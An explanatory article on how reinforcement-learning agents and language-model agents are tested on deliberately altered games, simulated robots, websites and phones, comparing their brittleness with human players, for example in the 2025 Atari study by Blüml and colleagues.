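# Testing trained policies in altered environments: how people and agents compare

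## What is a trained policy, and why alter its environment to test it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and changes over time to collect more reward. This training produces a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action based on what the program observes. Today the rule is usually a neural network. Researchers have trained policies that outscore people at dozens of video games, but some of these policies fail badly after a slight change to the game, sometimes even one that makes it easier. Researchers therefore test policies in altered environments, and in some studies people play the altered version too.

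### Agent, environment, reward and policy

The Atari tennis game Pong can illustrate the vocabulary. Two paddles, one at each side of the screen, bat a ball back and forth. The *agent* is the program that controls the right-hand paddle. The *environment* is everything the agent does not control: the ball, the opponent's paddle, the rules for how they move, and the scoring. The agent observes the screen and picks an action, such as moving the paddle up or down. The game then advances a step and the agent receives a *reward*, which is 1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent's paddle, and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one complete game, and its score is the sum of its rewards.

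A policy for Pong is any rule that chooses paddle movements based on what is on the screen. A programmer could write one, such as "Move towards the height of the ball", in a single line, but in reinforcement learning nobody writes the rule.

In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, presented the deep Q-network, or DQN, a system from the company DeepMind that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The network's input was the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Its output was one number for each available action, an estimate of the total reward that would follow if the agent took that action now and played as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for slightly less in this total, by a factor of 0.99 per step:

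r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + 0.99² r₃ + …

The policy is then simply to choose the action with the highest estimate.

At the start of training, the network's weights are random, so its estimates are useless and the agent acts at random. The agent stores each experience as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. The training program repeatedly draws random samples from these records. For each sample, it adjusts the weights to bring the network's estimate for the action taken closer to a target. The target is the reward the agent received plus 0.99 times the highest estimate for the next situation. During training, the share of random actions falls from 100% to 10%. DQN trained on about 38 days' worth of play for each game.

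Training changes the weights in response to reward in one particular environment, without any reference to balls or paddles. The policy can therefore pick up any regularity of that environment that helps to predict reward. Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network on each game and then tested it on the same, unmodified game.

### How scores came to support claims of human-level play

Raw Atari scores are hard to compare. One agent averaged about 100 points at Boxing and 1.5 million at Atlantis, according to the tables in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022). Researchers therefore report a *human-normalised score*:

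(A − R) / |H − R|

Here A is the agent's average score, H is a human reference player's score, and R is the *random baseline*, the average score of an agent that presses buttons at random. A result of 0 means the agent plays no better than random, and 1 means it plays at the level of the human reference. The vertical bars, which the 2015 formula lacked, make a negative difference positive, so they matter only when the human scores below the random baseline.

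Skiing is a good worked example because its scores are negative. The player skis downhill through a series of gates, each missed gate adds five seconds, and the score reflects the time taken. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports scores of −17,098.1 for random play, −4,336.9 for the human reference and −4,202.6 for its own agent. The agent is therefore 12,895.5 points above random play, and the human is 12,761.2 points above it. The ratio of the agent's margin to the human's is 1.01, so the agent scored slightly better than the human reference.

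The best possible score at Skiing is −3,272, or 1.08 on a scale where 1 is the human reference. An agent called MuZero reached about 275 on the same scale at Beam Rider. How far a score lies above 1 therefore depends heavily on the game, and averages over many games can mislead. MuZero had a higher average than Agent57 but scored below the human reference on six of 57 games.

The 2015 work compared DQN with a single professional games tester, who practised each game for around two hours and then played about 20 episodes of up to five minutes with the sound off. Mnih and colleagues counted 75% of the tester's normalised score as human level, and DQN reached that level on 29 of the 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) repeated the 75% figure for general readers in *From Pixels to Actions*. The broadcaster PBS (2015) also gave the figure, but said that DQN had performed as well as a professional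 tester overall.

Five years later Agent57, also from DeepMind, became the first agent to pass the human reference on all 57 games of the enlarged set. It passed the reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the console's 60 frames a second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* describes a successor that needed far fewer. The benchmark was meant to measure more than skill at games. In a post for DeepMind's website, the Agent57 team, listed there as Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues (2020), wrote that an agent which does sufficiently well on a sufficiently wide range of tasks "is classified as intelligent", with human performance as the usual standard for "sufficiently well". The word "superhuman" also became common. Even Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), who dispute what such scores prove in *Deep Reinforcement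 Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, grant that agents achieved "superhuman performance in all Atari games".

The human reference score is not very high, and Badia and colleagues acknowledge that it may understate what people can do. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited people online to play one of four games they had never played. Within 15 minutes, players reached the professional tester's level in three of the four. This comparison favors the newcomers somewhat, because it compares each person's best score so far with the tester's average. Still, in all four games, people needed only a few minutes to pass the score that a successor of DQN reached after 115 hours of play.

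A better human reference would change which raw score counts as 1 on the scale. A more basic limitation would remain, because A, R and H would still all come from the game in which the agent trained. The normalised score compares the agent with people in that game, but it does not show how the agent gets its points.

### Why a test in the training environment cannot expose a shortcut

Blüml and colleagues report that the opponent in Pong follows a fixed rule, moving its paddle up when the ball is above the paddle and down when the ball is below it. The height of the opponent's paddle is therefore a good guide to the height of the ball. An agent could learn to move its paddle towards the ball, or to ignore the ball and move towards the height of the opponent's paddle. In ordinary Pong, these two policies make much the same movements and can collect much the same reward. Training therefore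 does little to favour the first over the second, and someone who has only the scores cannot tell which one the agent learned. Running more episodes does not help, because the opponent tracks the ball in every one.

The opponent's paddle is a *shortcut* here, meaning a cue that predicts the right action in training but doesn't make it right. In Pong, a movement is right when it brings the agent's own paddle to the ball. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word for the decision rule that relies on such a cue, and illustrate it with a small image experiment. They trained a network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. Because it had learned to classify by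 position rather than shape, it dropped to random guessing when the experimenters broke the link between the two.

At least three rules fit the original images: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). A person would go by shape, but nothing in the training data marks that as the intended solution.

The standard safeguard in machine learning is to hold back part of the data and test on that. This catches *overfitting*, where a system does well on its training examples and poorly on fresh ones of the same kind. It does not catch shortcuts, because the held-back images come from the same source and contain the same coincidences. Atari researchers usually have no separate set of games to hold back, but they do add some randomness. Mnih and colleagues varied the opening conditions of each test episode, and under a later protocol the game repeats the agent's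 previous action a quarter of the time, whatever the agent has just chosen. These measures make it harder to succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves, but the opponent in Pong still follows the ball.

Looking inside the network does not always reveal how an agent plays. One common technique produces an importance map, a picture of the screen regions that most affect the network's choice. Blüml and colleagues report that when Delfosse and colleagues tried this on Pong in 2024, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope from an agent that had understood the game. But the agents were using the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. This became clear when the experimenters hid the opponent or altered its behaviour, and the agents' scores dropped.

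Psychologists who study animals know the problem well. Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story, from a personal communication, about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was odd because rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour.

### Changing the environment on purpose

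A *distribution shift* is any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in a test. Shifts happen naturally whenever people use a system somewhere new. A *variation* is a shift that an experimenter makes deliberately by changing the training environment in a known way, so that it is clear what triggered a fall in score.

Blüml and colleagues built a large collection of variations on Atari games. The games' source code is not public, so they overwrite values in the console's memory while the game runs. In their main Pong variation, the program reads the ball's horizontal velocity and holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The agent's task and the ball's rules of motion are unchanged, but the opponent's paddle no longer shows where the ball is when the agent has to get into position. Of the two policies described above,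 the one that follows the ball should play much as before, while the one that copies the opponent should start to miss.

Another variation stops all the cars in Freeway, a game where a chicken has to cross a busy road. A variation of Space Invaders moves the player's shields sideways by one or three pixels, which many people would not notice.

A *zero-shot test* runs the policy on a variation without further training on it. An agent that practised against the frozen opponent could learn to follow the ball, and its score would then reflect the new training as well as the old policy. A policy is *brittle* if it loses a large part of its score under a change that leaves the task's goal and required skills intact.

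### Why people play the variation too

A drop in score on a variation has at least two possible explanations. The policy may have depended on something the experimenter removed, or the variation may be harder. If the experimenter doubled the speed of the ball, most players would do worse, but that would not show they had relied on a shortcut. Blüml and colleagues make this criticism of earlier tests that used more complex versions of the training task, because a policy that fails such a test may only be bad at adapting to something more difficult.

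They use *simplifications*, which are variations of a game on which people who know the original score at least as well as before. Stopping the traffic in Freeway seems to be one, but having people play it gives better evidence than a designer's opinion that it is easy. In a *paired study*, people and agents play the same original game and the same variation. If people keep their scores and the agent's score drops, it is less likely that the agent did worse because the variation is harder.

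Suppose, using invented numbers, that people maintain their scores on one in five of the variations that are harder and on four in five of those that are not. Suppose also that a new variation is equally likely to be harder or not. People then play it and maintain their scores. This result is four times as probable if the variation is not harder, so the odds that it is harder fall from 1:1 to 1:4, a probability of 20%. Added difficulty could still explain a drop in the agent's score, but that explanation is now less likely, and it is more likely than before that the agent depends on something the experimenter changed.

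The people in such a study need not be experts, or even as good as the agent. In another invented example, a policy beats the Pong opponent by 18 points in the ordinary game but loses by 10 when the opponent freezes, while a group of casual players loses by 5 in the ordinary game and by 4 when the opponent freezes. The policy is far better at ordinary Pong, but its score collapses after the change while the people's scores hold steady. The study therefore has to compare each side's score with its own score in the ordinary game, as a relative change after subtracting what random play would earn in each version.

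## What do altered environments show when only agents are tested?

Researchers have tested trained agents in altered environments since at least 2017, first in arcade games and now also with simulated robots, websites and phones. In most of these tests, no person tried the altered version. The agents usually score lower after the change, and comparing the drops shows which changes hurt an agent most and which agents cope best, but it is much harder to tell why an agent's score dropped.

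### What an experimenter can change

Freezing the opponent in Pong changes a different part of the game from repainting the ball. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort changes by the part they affect. They start with a single step of play, which involves a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r. For the first step of an episode, the probability of any particular combination is a product of five factors:

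p(s) × p(o | s) × π(a | o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

The vertical bar means "given". In order, the factors describe which state the episode starts in, what the agent observes in that state, which action the policy produces, how the environment responds, and what reward follows. An experimenter can interfere with any of them, including the third, even though the policy belongs to the agent. Wibowo and colleagues separate the policy that training improves from the machinery that carries it out, and a faulty controller can corrupt the output of a good policy.

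To the agent, opponents and other characters are part of how the environment responds, so they have no factor of their own. Listing them separately still helps, because a person would notice at once that an opponent was playing differently.

Changes also differ in whether they make the task easier or harder. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote a set of Atari games so that other researchers could edit the rules, and the examples below come from their paper, *JAXtari*.

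| What changes | Looks easier | Looks harder |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Enduro: the whole road surface shows, not just its edges | Beam Rider: fog hides the upper two thirds of the screen |
| Dynamics | Asteroids: the asteroids move more slowly | Breakout: the paddle is always small |
| Starting state | Alien: the player starts with extra lives | Beam Rider: the player has one life and can't earn more |
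| Reward | Enduro: driving at top speed earns a bonus | Bank Heist: blowing up a police car costs 500 points |
| Other agents | Bank Heist: there are no police cars | Alien: the aliens chase the player almost constantly |

Some changes, such as painting all the cars in Freeway black, seem to make the game neither easier nor harder, but these judgments about difficulty are guesses from reading the rules. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes comparisons ambiguous. They want results for visual changes, simplifications and harder variants kept separate.

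Reward changes are a particularly poor fit for a zero-shot test. In the altered Bank Heist, for example, each police car destroyed loses the player 500 points. A policy that has stopped learning picks its actions from the screen, so it will keep dropping dynamite as before. Its score collapses, even though it plays the original game as well as ever. A person would also keep destroying the cars until someone mentioned the new rule or they noticed it from the score.

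### The contextual decision process

Researchers formally describe an ordinary game as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a rule for rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

An altered game is then a second process that shares most of its parts with the original. A *contextual* Markov decision process is a family of processes that includes both, and fixing an extra variable, the context c, picks out one member. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) uses this framework and credits it to Hallak and colleagues (2015) and Kirk and colleagues (2023). For Pong, c could be a switch that is 0 when the opponent plays normally and 1 when it freezes. For Breakout, c could be a list of the paddle's width, the ball's speed and the colours.

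J(π, c) is the average score of policy π in context c. A zero-shot test compares J(π, c) in π's training contexts to J(π, c) in a new context.

Mesbah and Wu split the context into a behavioural part, which contains the rules by which the environment responds to the agent, and a physical part, which contains the layout and positions. Making the floor slippery changes the behavioural part, and moving the furniture changes the physical part. If only the physical part changes, what the agent has learned about the rules is still true, and one would hope that the agent could keep using it.

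### How researchers build a variation

HackAtari, the tool used to freeze the opponent in Pong, edits the original game's memory, so it can change only what is stored there. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her baby, an experimenter can use it to stop the monkeys from appearing but not to move the ladders, because their positions are not stored in memory.

The alternative is to reimplement the game. Tosch, Clary and colleagues did this for Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders in *Toybox* (2019), which stores each game's state in a form that experimenters can read and edit. JAXtari covers 45 games, though several, including Amidar, have no modifications yet. Experimenters can replace part of a game's code before it starts, for example by swapping the routine that controls the monkeys for one that does nothing, or they can let each step run normally and then edit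 the result, deleting any monkeys. JAXtari can also move the ladders.

The rewritten games are also fast. Thousands of copies run at once on a graphics processor, and training an agent from screen images for 100 million steps took 32 minutes on average.

A rewritten game may differ from the original in ways that nobody intended. Delfosse and colleagues aim for rewrites that are as hard to learn as the originals, but they do not claim exact copies. They do not expect a policy trained on the original to work in the rewrite, because policies are sensitive to tiny differences in timing and randomness. To check the rules, one language model compiles a specification from manuals and documentation, and another compares the specification with the new code. People then play the two versions side by side. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping on ice floes, the second model flagged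 an undocumented rule that reversing the ice removes a block from the igloo unless the igloo is finished. The human testers found the same rule in the original.

In simulated robotics, experimenters can change physical quantities such as friction, gravity or the delay before a command takes effect. Because these quantities can be changed gradually, a study can, for example, increase gravity in small steps and plot the agent's score against it.

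A level generator is a program that builds each level from a starting number, called a seed, and a new seed gives a new level. The experimenter trains the agent on some seeds and tests it on others, without designing any particular change.

For phones and websites, researchers often put software between the agent and the device. This software can rotate the screen, insert an advertisement or silently discard a tap.

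### The early experiments, 2017 to 2019

*Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) compared two kinds of agent on variations of Breakout. One was A3C, then a standard deep reinforcement learning method. The other, the Schema Network, received a description of the objects in the game and learned cause-and-effect rules about them. The agents trained on ordinary Breakout or a small version of it, and were then tested without further training on versions with the paddle slightly raised or a wall in front of the bricks. A3C transferred badly, and the Schema Network did much better.

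A wall in front of the bricks makes the game harder for any player, so part of A3C's loss there may not be due to brittleness. The raised paddle is a better test of brittleness because it leaves slightly less time to reach the ball but otherwise keeps the game the same. The Schema Network's results also show that a player could do well on the new versions without practicing on them, though the network had the advantage of being given the objects.

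In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues studied agents trained to play Amidar, a game in which the player travels over a grid while avoiding enemies. They distinguished three kinds of situation by how unfamiliar they are to the agent: those that come up in its own play, those that are possible in the game but that the agent never reaches, and those that arise only if an experimenter edits the game. The agents made poor decisions in situations that differed only slightly from those in their own play, even though nobody had chosen these situations to make them fail.

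This finding affects how to interpret high scores in general, because an agent that plays well also controls what it encounters. It can keep returning to the same familiar positions, and its score is then weak evidence of how well it would play in the rest of the game.

Also in 2018, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling used the alternative modes and difficulty levels that Atari's programmers had built into many games. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* they trained agents on the default setting of four games (Freeway, Breakout, Space Invaders and H.E.R.O.) and tested them on other settings. The agents transferred poorly, although standard techniques against overfitting helped. The designers meant these modes for people, which is some reason to think people could play them. But difficulty settings exist to make a game harder, so a drop in performance after changing them is not very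 surprising.

CoinRun avoids this problem. In this game, the agent runs and jumps through a level towards a coin, and a generator supplies as many levels as the experimenter wants. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested every agent on new levels. The difference between an agent's success on the training levels and on the new ones is the *generalisation gap*. It shrank as the number of training levels grew, but it was substantial below about 4,000 levels and had not closed at 16,000.

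The new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, so they are no harder on average. The gap therefore reflects familiarity with particular levels, and showing this doesn't require human players. But like held-back images, the new levels contain the same coincidences as the old ones. The coin was always at the far end, and later experimenters found agents that ran there even after the coin had been moved.

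### Games, robots and world models in 2026

Experiments with newer tools support the earlier Atari results. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on 15 unmodified JAXtari games using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method, then tested them on modified versions without further training. Scores, measured relative to random play, fell under most modifications and rarely rose. On several games, the agents failed when a modification simplified the game or changed only its images. The study used only three training runs per game, but it tested a more varied set of changes than earlier Atari work did.

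One response is to train agents to handle change, for instance by varying friction and gravity or by letting a second program push the robot around while it learns. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 14 such "robust" methods with six standard ones over 220 alterations, mostly on simulated robots and vehicles. They put each task's scores on a common scale and grouped the alterations into four levels of severity. The robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe, and both groups got worse as the alterations became more severe.

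Methods did not reliably work best on the kind of change they were designed for. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues combined several changes at once, and the best method that learns by interacting and the best that learns from stored data both fell below half their normal scores. Wibowo and colleagues found, compatibly, that the ranking of three learning methods in small grid worlds depended on which component had changed. They conclude that evidence of robustness to one kind of change does not support a general claim of robustness. That seems right, and the same applies to brittleness, since an agent that fails when the colours change may cope well with a new layout.

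Some of the losses in RobustRLlib are hard to attribute to the policy. Delaying the commands to a simulated walking robot reduced its score by about two thirds, but any controller would have trouble with the delay because a late correction makes the robot fall over. Other losses seem stranger. A robot policy that works from camera images kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. By the benchmark's own measure, a change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did, yet it had almost no effect on the policy's performance. The size of a change in the images is evidently a poor predictor of its effect on performance. It is an open question whether a person who had to rely on the blurred images would also struggle.

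Mesbah and Wu looked at an earlier stage, before the agent turns what it knows into actions. A *world model* is a network that learns to predict what will happen after each action, so that an agent can plan with it. They trained two such systems in one room of a four-room grid and tested their predictions in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. Their measure compares the average prediction error in the new room with the error in training:

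G = log₁₀(new error / training error)

A value of 0 means no deterioration, and 1 means ten times the error. When the network received its position as coordinates on the whole map, its errors grew in the new rooms, especially far from where it had trained. They grew much less when it received only its distances to nearby obstacles, and a mixture of the two gave results in between.

The learning systems were the same each time, so much of the difference came from the agent's input. Some of the error with coordinates was unavoidable, because coordinates do not reveal where the obstacles are in an unfamiliar room. Mesbah and Wu therefore ran separate tests that moved the room without changing its layout, so that missing information about obstacles could not explain the errors. They measured predictions rather than scores, so the results do not show how many points an agent would lose through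 these errors.

### Language-model agents on altered websites and phones

The agents that now book restaurants and fill in forms are language models. They receive a screenshot, often with the page's code, and reply with an action such as a click or some text to type. They learned mostly from enormous amounts of text and images, rather than from one particular website as DQN learned from Pong, so the unaltered site in these tests is only a normally working version used for comparison. A drop in performance on the altered site shows that the agent is sensitive to the change, but it is weaker evidence of fitting to the original than a similar drop would be for DQN.

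Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites for *StressWeb*, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Each site has one clean version and six altered ones. Scripts check which milestones the agent reaches in each task, and the score is the percentage reached. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested computer science graduate students as a reference group, which is unusual for this kind of benchmark.

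| Version of the site | Agents' average score | People's score | People's average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.3% | 100% | 7.0 |
| Clutter and decoys in the page's code | 49.8% | 100% | 7.0 |
| Elements resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% | 100% | 7.0 |
| Clicks and typing fail at random | 46.1% | 100% | 10.3 |
| Pop-up windows interrupt | 43.0% | 100% | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% | 100% | 7.8 |
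| Some buttons need a double click, without notice | 26.2% | 100% | 7.7 |

The clean average is the figure Bai and colleagues report. The eight individual scores they list average 53.9%, but the difference does not change the overall finding.

The double click halved the agents' score but added less than one step per task for the students. A written notice on the page helped the agents only a little. In about 96% of their attempts on these two versions, the agents took the same action twice in a row, compared with 58% on the clean sites. One agent repeated an action 92 times. The agents had a limit of 100 steps, and several models came close to it on average, so some of them may have run out of steps. That limit would hardly affect a person who needs eight steps.

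Random failures, by contrast, make the task take more steps for everyone. Each action failed with a probability of 0.35, so a player who kept retrying would need about 10.8 steps (7.0 / 0.65) instead of 7.0. The students needed 10.3. The extra steps could account for part of the agents' loss on this version.

Results on phones span a similar range. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) added 24 kinds of disturbance to 116 existing Android phone tasks. Some change how the screen looks (larger text, a rotated display), some interfere with the agent's taps, and some insert an unexpected screen, such as an advertisement or a permission request. The paper reports that the scores of eight openly available agents fell by 13 to 36 percentage points, although its scores for each type of disturbance imply a fall of only about 7 points for one agent. That agent started at 33%, so its score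 had little room to fall, and the small loss should be read with care.

Liu and colleagues also examined the failed attempts, which are more informative than the scores. After the display changed, some agents kept tapping the place where a button used to be, in extreme cases dozens of times. Other agents closed an advertisement correctly and then forgot what they had been doing. The repeated tapping is hard to attribute to the difficulty of the altered phone, since the button is in plain view.

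Their attempted remedy has the model check at each step whether it is stuck, whether its last action worked, and whether it is still on the task. With this check, one agent's failures fell from 60 tasks to 50 on the disturbed phones and from 44 to 35 on the undisturbed ones. The difference between the two settings barely changed, from 16 tasks to 15. Much of what the disturbances exposed was therefore a weakness the agent already had on a normal phone.

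In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and altered the information an agent works with. They changed one of four sources: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the description of a software tool. In each source they removed something, added something irrelevant or inserted an error, which gives 12 kinds of change. They applied every kind to 25 tasks from each of two existing benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from banking, consulting and law, the average score of ten models fell from 70.3 to 55.0 after the changes. On Toolathlon, a set of tasks in everyday software, the average fell from 25.0 to 18.4.

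The averages hide large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks, 88.0, but fell to 47.0 when the tasks were altered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 84.0 to 80.3. With 25 tasks, each is worth four points, so the gap between the two starting scores means little, but a 41-point drop is large enough to matter. Someone choosing between these two models by their unaltered scores would have picked the less dependable one.

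Yet several of these changes would also cause a person to make mistakes. On Toolathlon, leaving information out of the user's request did the most harm. The agent could ask for the information, but it first had to notice that something was missing. False tool descriptions were also harmful, partly because they cause no error message, and a new employee given a wrong manual would make mistakes too. Xu and colleagues had a second language model confirm that each altered task still had a solution, but the altered tasks may still be harder than the originals.

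### A harder task or a brittle policy?

Suppose that an agent's score falls from 80 to 50 when the context changes from c₀ to c₁. Write B(c) for the score of a competent player in the same context. The agent's loss then splits into two parts:

J(π, c₀) − J(π, c₁) = [B(c₀) − B(c₁)] + [(B(c₁) − J(π, c₁)) − (B(c₀) − J(π, c₀))]

An agent's loss in an altered environment is the sum of what a competent player loses and how much further the agent falls behind that player. If the agent loses 30 points and the competent player also drops from 90 to 60, the agent's whole loss comes from the task becoming harder. If the competent player stays at 90, the agent has fallen 30 points further behind, and its policy looks brittle. An experiment with one agent can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the agent's total loss, which is 30 points in both.

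Agent-only studies have ways around this. CoinRun's generator keeps the first bracket near zero on average. An experimenter can also train and test a fresh agent on the altered version, which takes little compute with JAXtari. But the fresh agent has practised on the new version and may have found a new shortcut there. A second agent can also serve as the competent player. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 80.3 shows that most of the altered APEX-Agents tasks were still within reach of a similar system, so Flash's collapse cannot be entirely due to their difficulty. If both models had collapsed, the comparison could not have shown whether the tasks were too hard or the two agents shared a weakness.

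People are less likely to share it. The students in StressWeb serve as B, and judging by their scores, nearly all of the agents' loss on the double-click sites belongs in the second bracket. The students are not an ideal reference, because they score 100% on everything and a small increase in difficulty would show only in their number of steps. Casual players of Atari games would be more informative, because their scores have plenty of room to rise or fall.

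## What happened when people and agents played the same altered Atari games?

The Pong agents that used the opponent's paddle to find the ball prompted a larger study of 15 Atari games in May 2025. Blüml and colleagues had people and agents play each game in its original form and one altered form. People scored higher on the altered version of 13 games. Every kind of agent that played from the screen image lost more than half its score on at least two thirds of the games it was tested on.

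### From one shortcut in Pong to hundreds of altered games

Importance maps had failed to reveal the Pong agents' shortcut, which became clear only when researchers changed the game. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) point out in *HackAtari* that such a map shows which parts of the screen affect a choice but not how the network uses them. An agent that reads the ball's height from the opponent's paddle can produce much the same map as one that follows the ball and also tracks the opponent.

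The game stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells of the console's memory, numbers 21 and 50. Writing to cell 21 moves the paddle, but writing to cell 50 has no effect because the game never uses the new value and replaces it at the next step. To freeze the opponent while the ball is heading for the agent, the program therefore keeps putting the paddle's previous height back into cell 21. The opponent moves normally again once the agent has returned the ball.

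While the ball approaches the player, the opponent's paddle is frozen, so its position shows only where the ball started. This doesn't hurt a player who watches the ball, and even helps, because the opponent is slower to get back into position. The PPO agents, however, went from winning by about 18 points to losing by about 15.

Similarly, in Freeway, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 paints every car black. Another group of cells controls how the cars move, and giving them all the same value makes the cars drive side by side. Some edits must be repeated at every step, while others, such as swapping a maze, happen once when the game restarts.

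HackAtari began in 2024 with 50 variations of 16 games, and by the time of the 2025 study it had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. They include Donkey Kong without barrels, Skiing with gates that drift from side to side, and Freeway with invisible cars. Most are meant to be no harder than the original, though the invisible cars clearly make Freeway harder.

Blüml and colleagues needed people to play to confirm that the variations they chose were simplifications. They write in their paper's title that agents are "not even close to Human Intelligence", but in a footnote they limit "intelligence" to the ability to adapt to such structural simplifications.

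### The agents and the people

The study tested six kinds of agent that play from the screen image. DQN, as described earlier, estimates the total reward that will follow each action. Three of the others are refinements of it:

- C51 estimates how likely different totals are, rather than only their average.
- MDQN adds a term to the reward that makes training more stable.
- i-DQN learns a series of estimates, each of which serves as the target for the next.

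PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from such estimates, and IMPALA is designed to train across many machines. The study also included agents that receive a description of the objects on the screen. These agents generally handled the changes better, but their performance still fell a lot under most gameplay changes.

Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and used published copies of the other five kinds. All six kinds had trained for 200 million frames of the original game, which is nearly 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second. Each agent then played 30 episodes of each version, spread over three random seeds, with no further training. The published scores are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and average the rest.

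Blüml and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in studies. Of the 160 who completed the study, they analysed 128 (eight or nine per game), after excluding people who had skipped a phase, stopped playing or reported technical problems. Another passage of the paper gives the number as 134. Participants were aged 18 to 73, with an average age of 33. The researchers chose not to recruit professional gamers, because someone who is good at any new game could do well on the variation without carrying much over from the original.

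Each person played one game in the browser, with the arrow keys and the space bar. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played a scored round of it for another 15 minutes, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. They earned £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores in the last two rounds, not on the difference between those scores. The information page for Freeway stated that the cars in the modified version would be stationary.

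Everyone played the original first and the variation second, and no group played the original twice. Practice may therefore have raised people's scores on the variation, or tiredness may have lowered them. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, while the agents' policies stayed fixed. But the agents had spent about 1,850 times as long on the original as even the people who practised for the full 15 minutes.

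### The scores

The table gives average scores on 11 of the 15 games, with the score on the original game before the arrow and the score on the altered game after it. The last column shows the score on the altered game for an agent that presses buttons at random.

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | Random play, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: the player's character becomes a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 1 |
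| Asterix: the player's character becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 2,063 |
| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 0 |
| Bowling: only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 | 90 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 0.5 |
| Frostbite: the ice floes line up and stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 8 |
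| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 202 |
| River Raid: the player can shoot only when there is no way round | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 520 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 0 |
| StarGunner: no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 656 |

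On the other four games, Pong, Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders, people's averages rose a little and the agents' fell, in most cases steeply.

To compare games, Blüml and colleagues subtract random play's score in each version from the agent's score, then calculate the relative change. By this measure, IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15 games. These include Bowling, where its raw score rose from 45 to 62 but random play scores 90 in the altered version. The same calculation from the published averages gives 12 games for MDQN, 13 for PPO and for i-DQN, and 14 for DQN. C51 lost more than half on eight of the ten games for which trained agents were available.

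The people's averages are rough because so few people played each game. On six of the 13 games where people improved (Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest), the 95% confidence intervals for the original and the variation don't overlap. On the other seven, they do. In Frostbite, for example, the interval runs from 167 to 2,834 on the original and from 1,369 to 15,306 on the variation. The overlap doesn't rule out a real improvement, since the same people played both versions and each may have beaten their own earlier score, but some of the 13 gains could be due to chance or practice. In Amidar, people's average tripled even though the change seems to affect only how the player's character looks.

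The contrast with agents would hold even if people had only maintained their scores instead of improving them. In games such as Kangaroo and Seaquest, the difference between people and agents is much too large for the uncertainty in people's average scores to change this conclusion.

### Four games in which the agents collapsed

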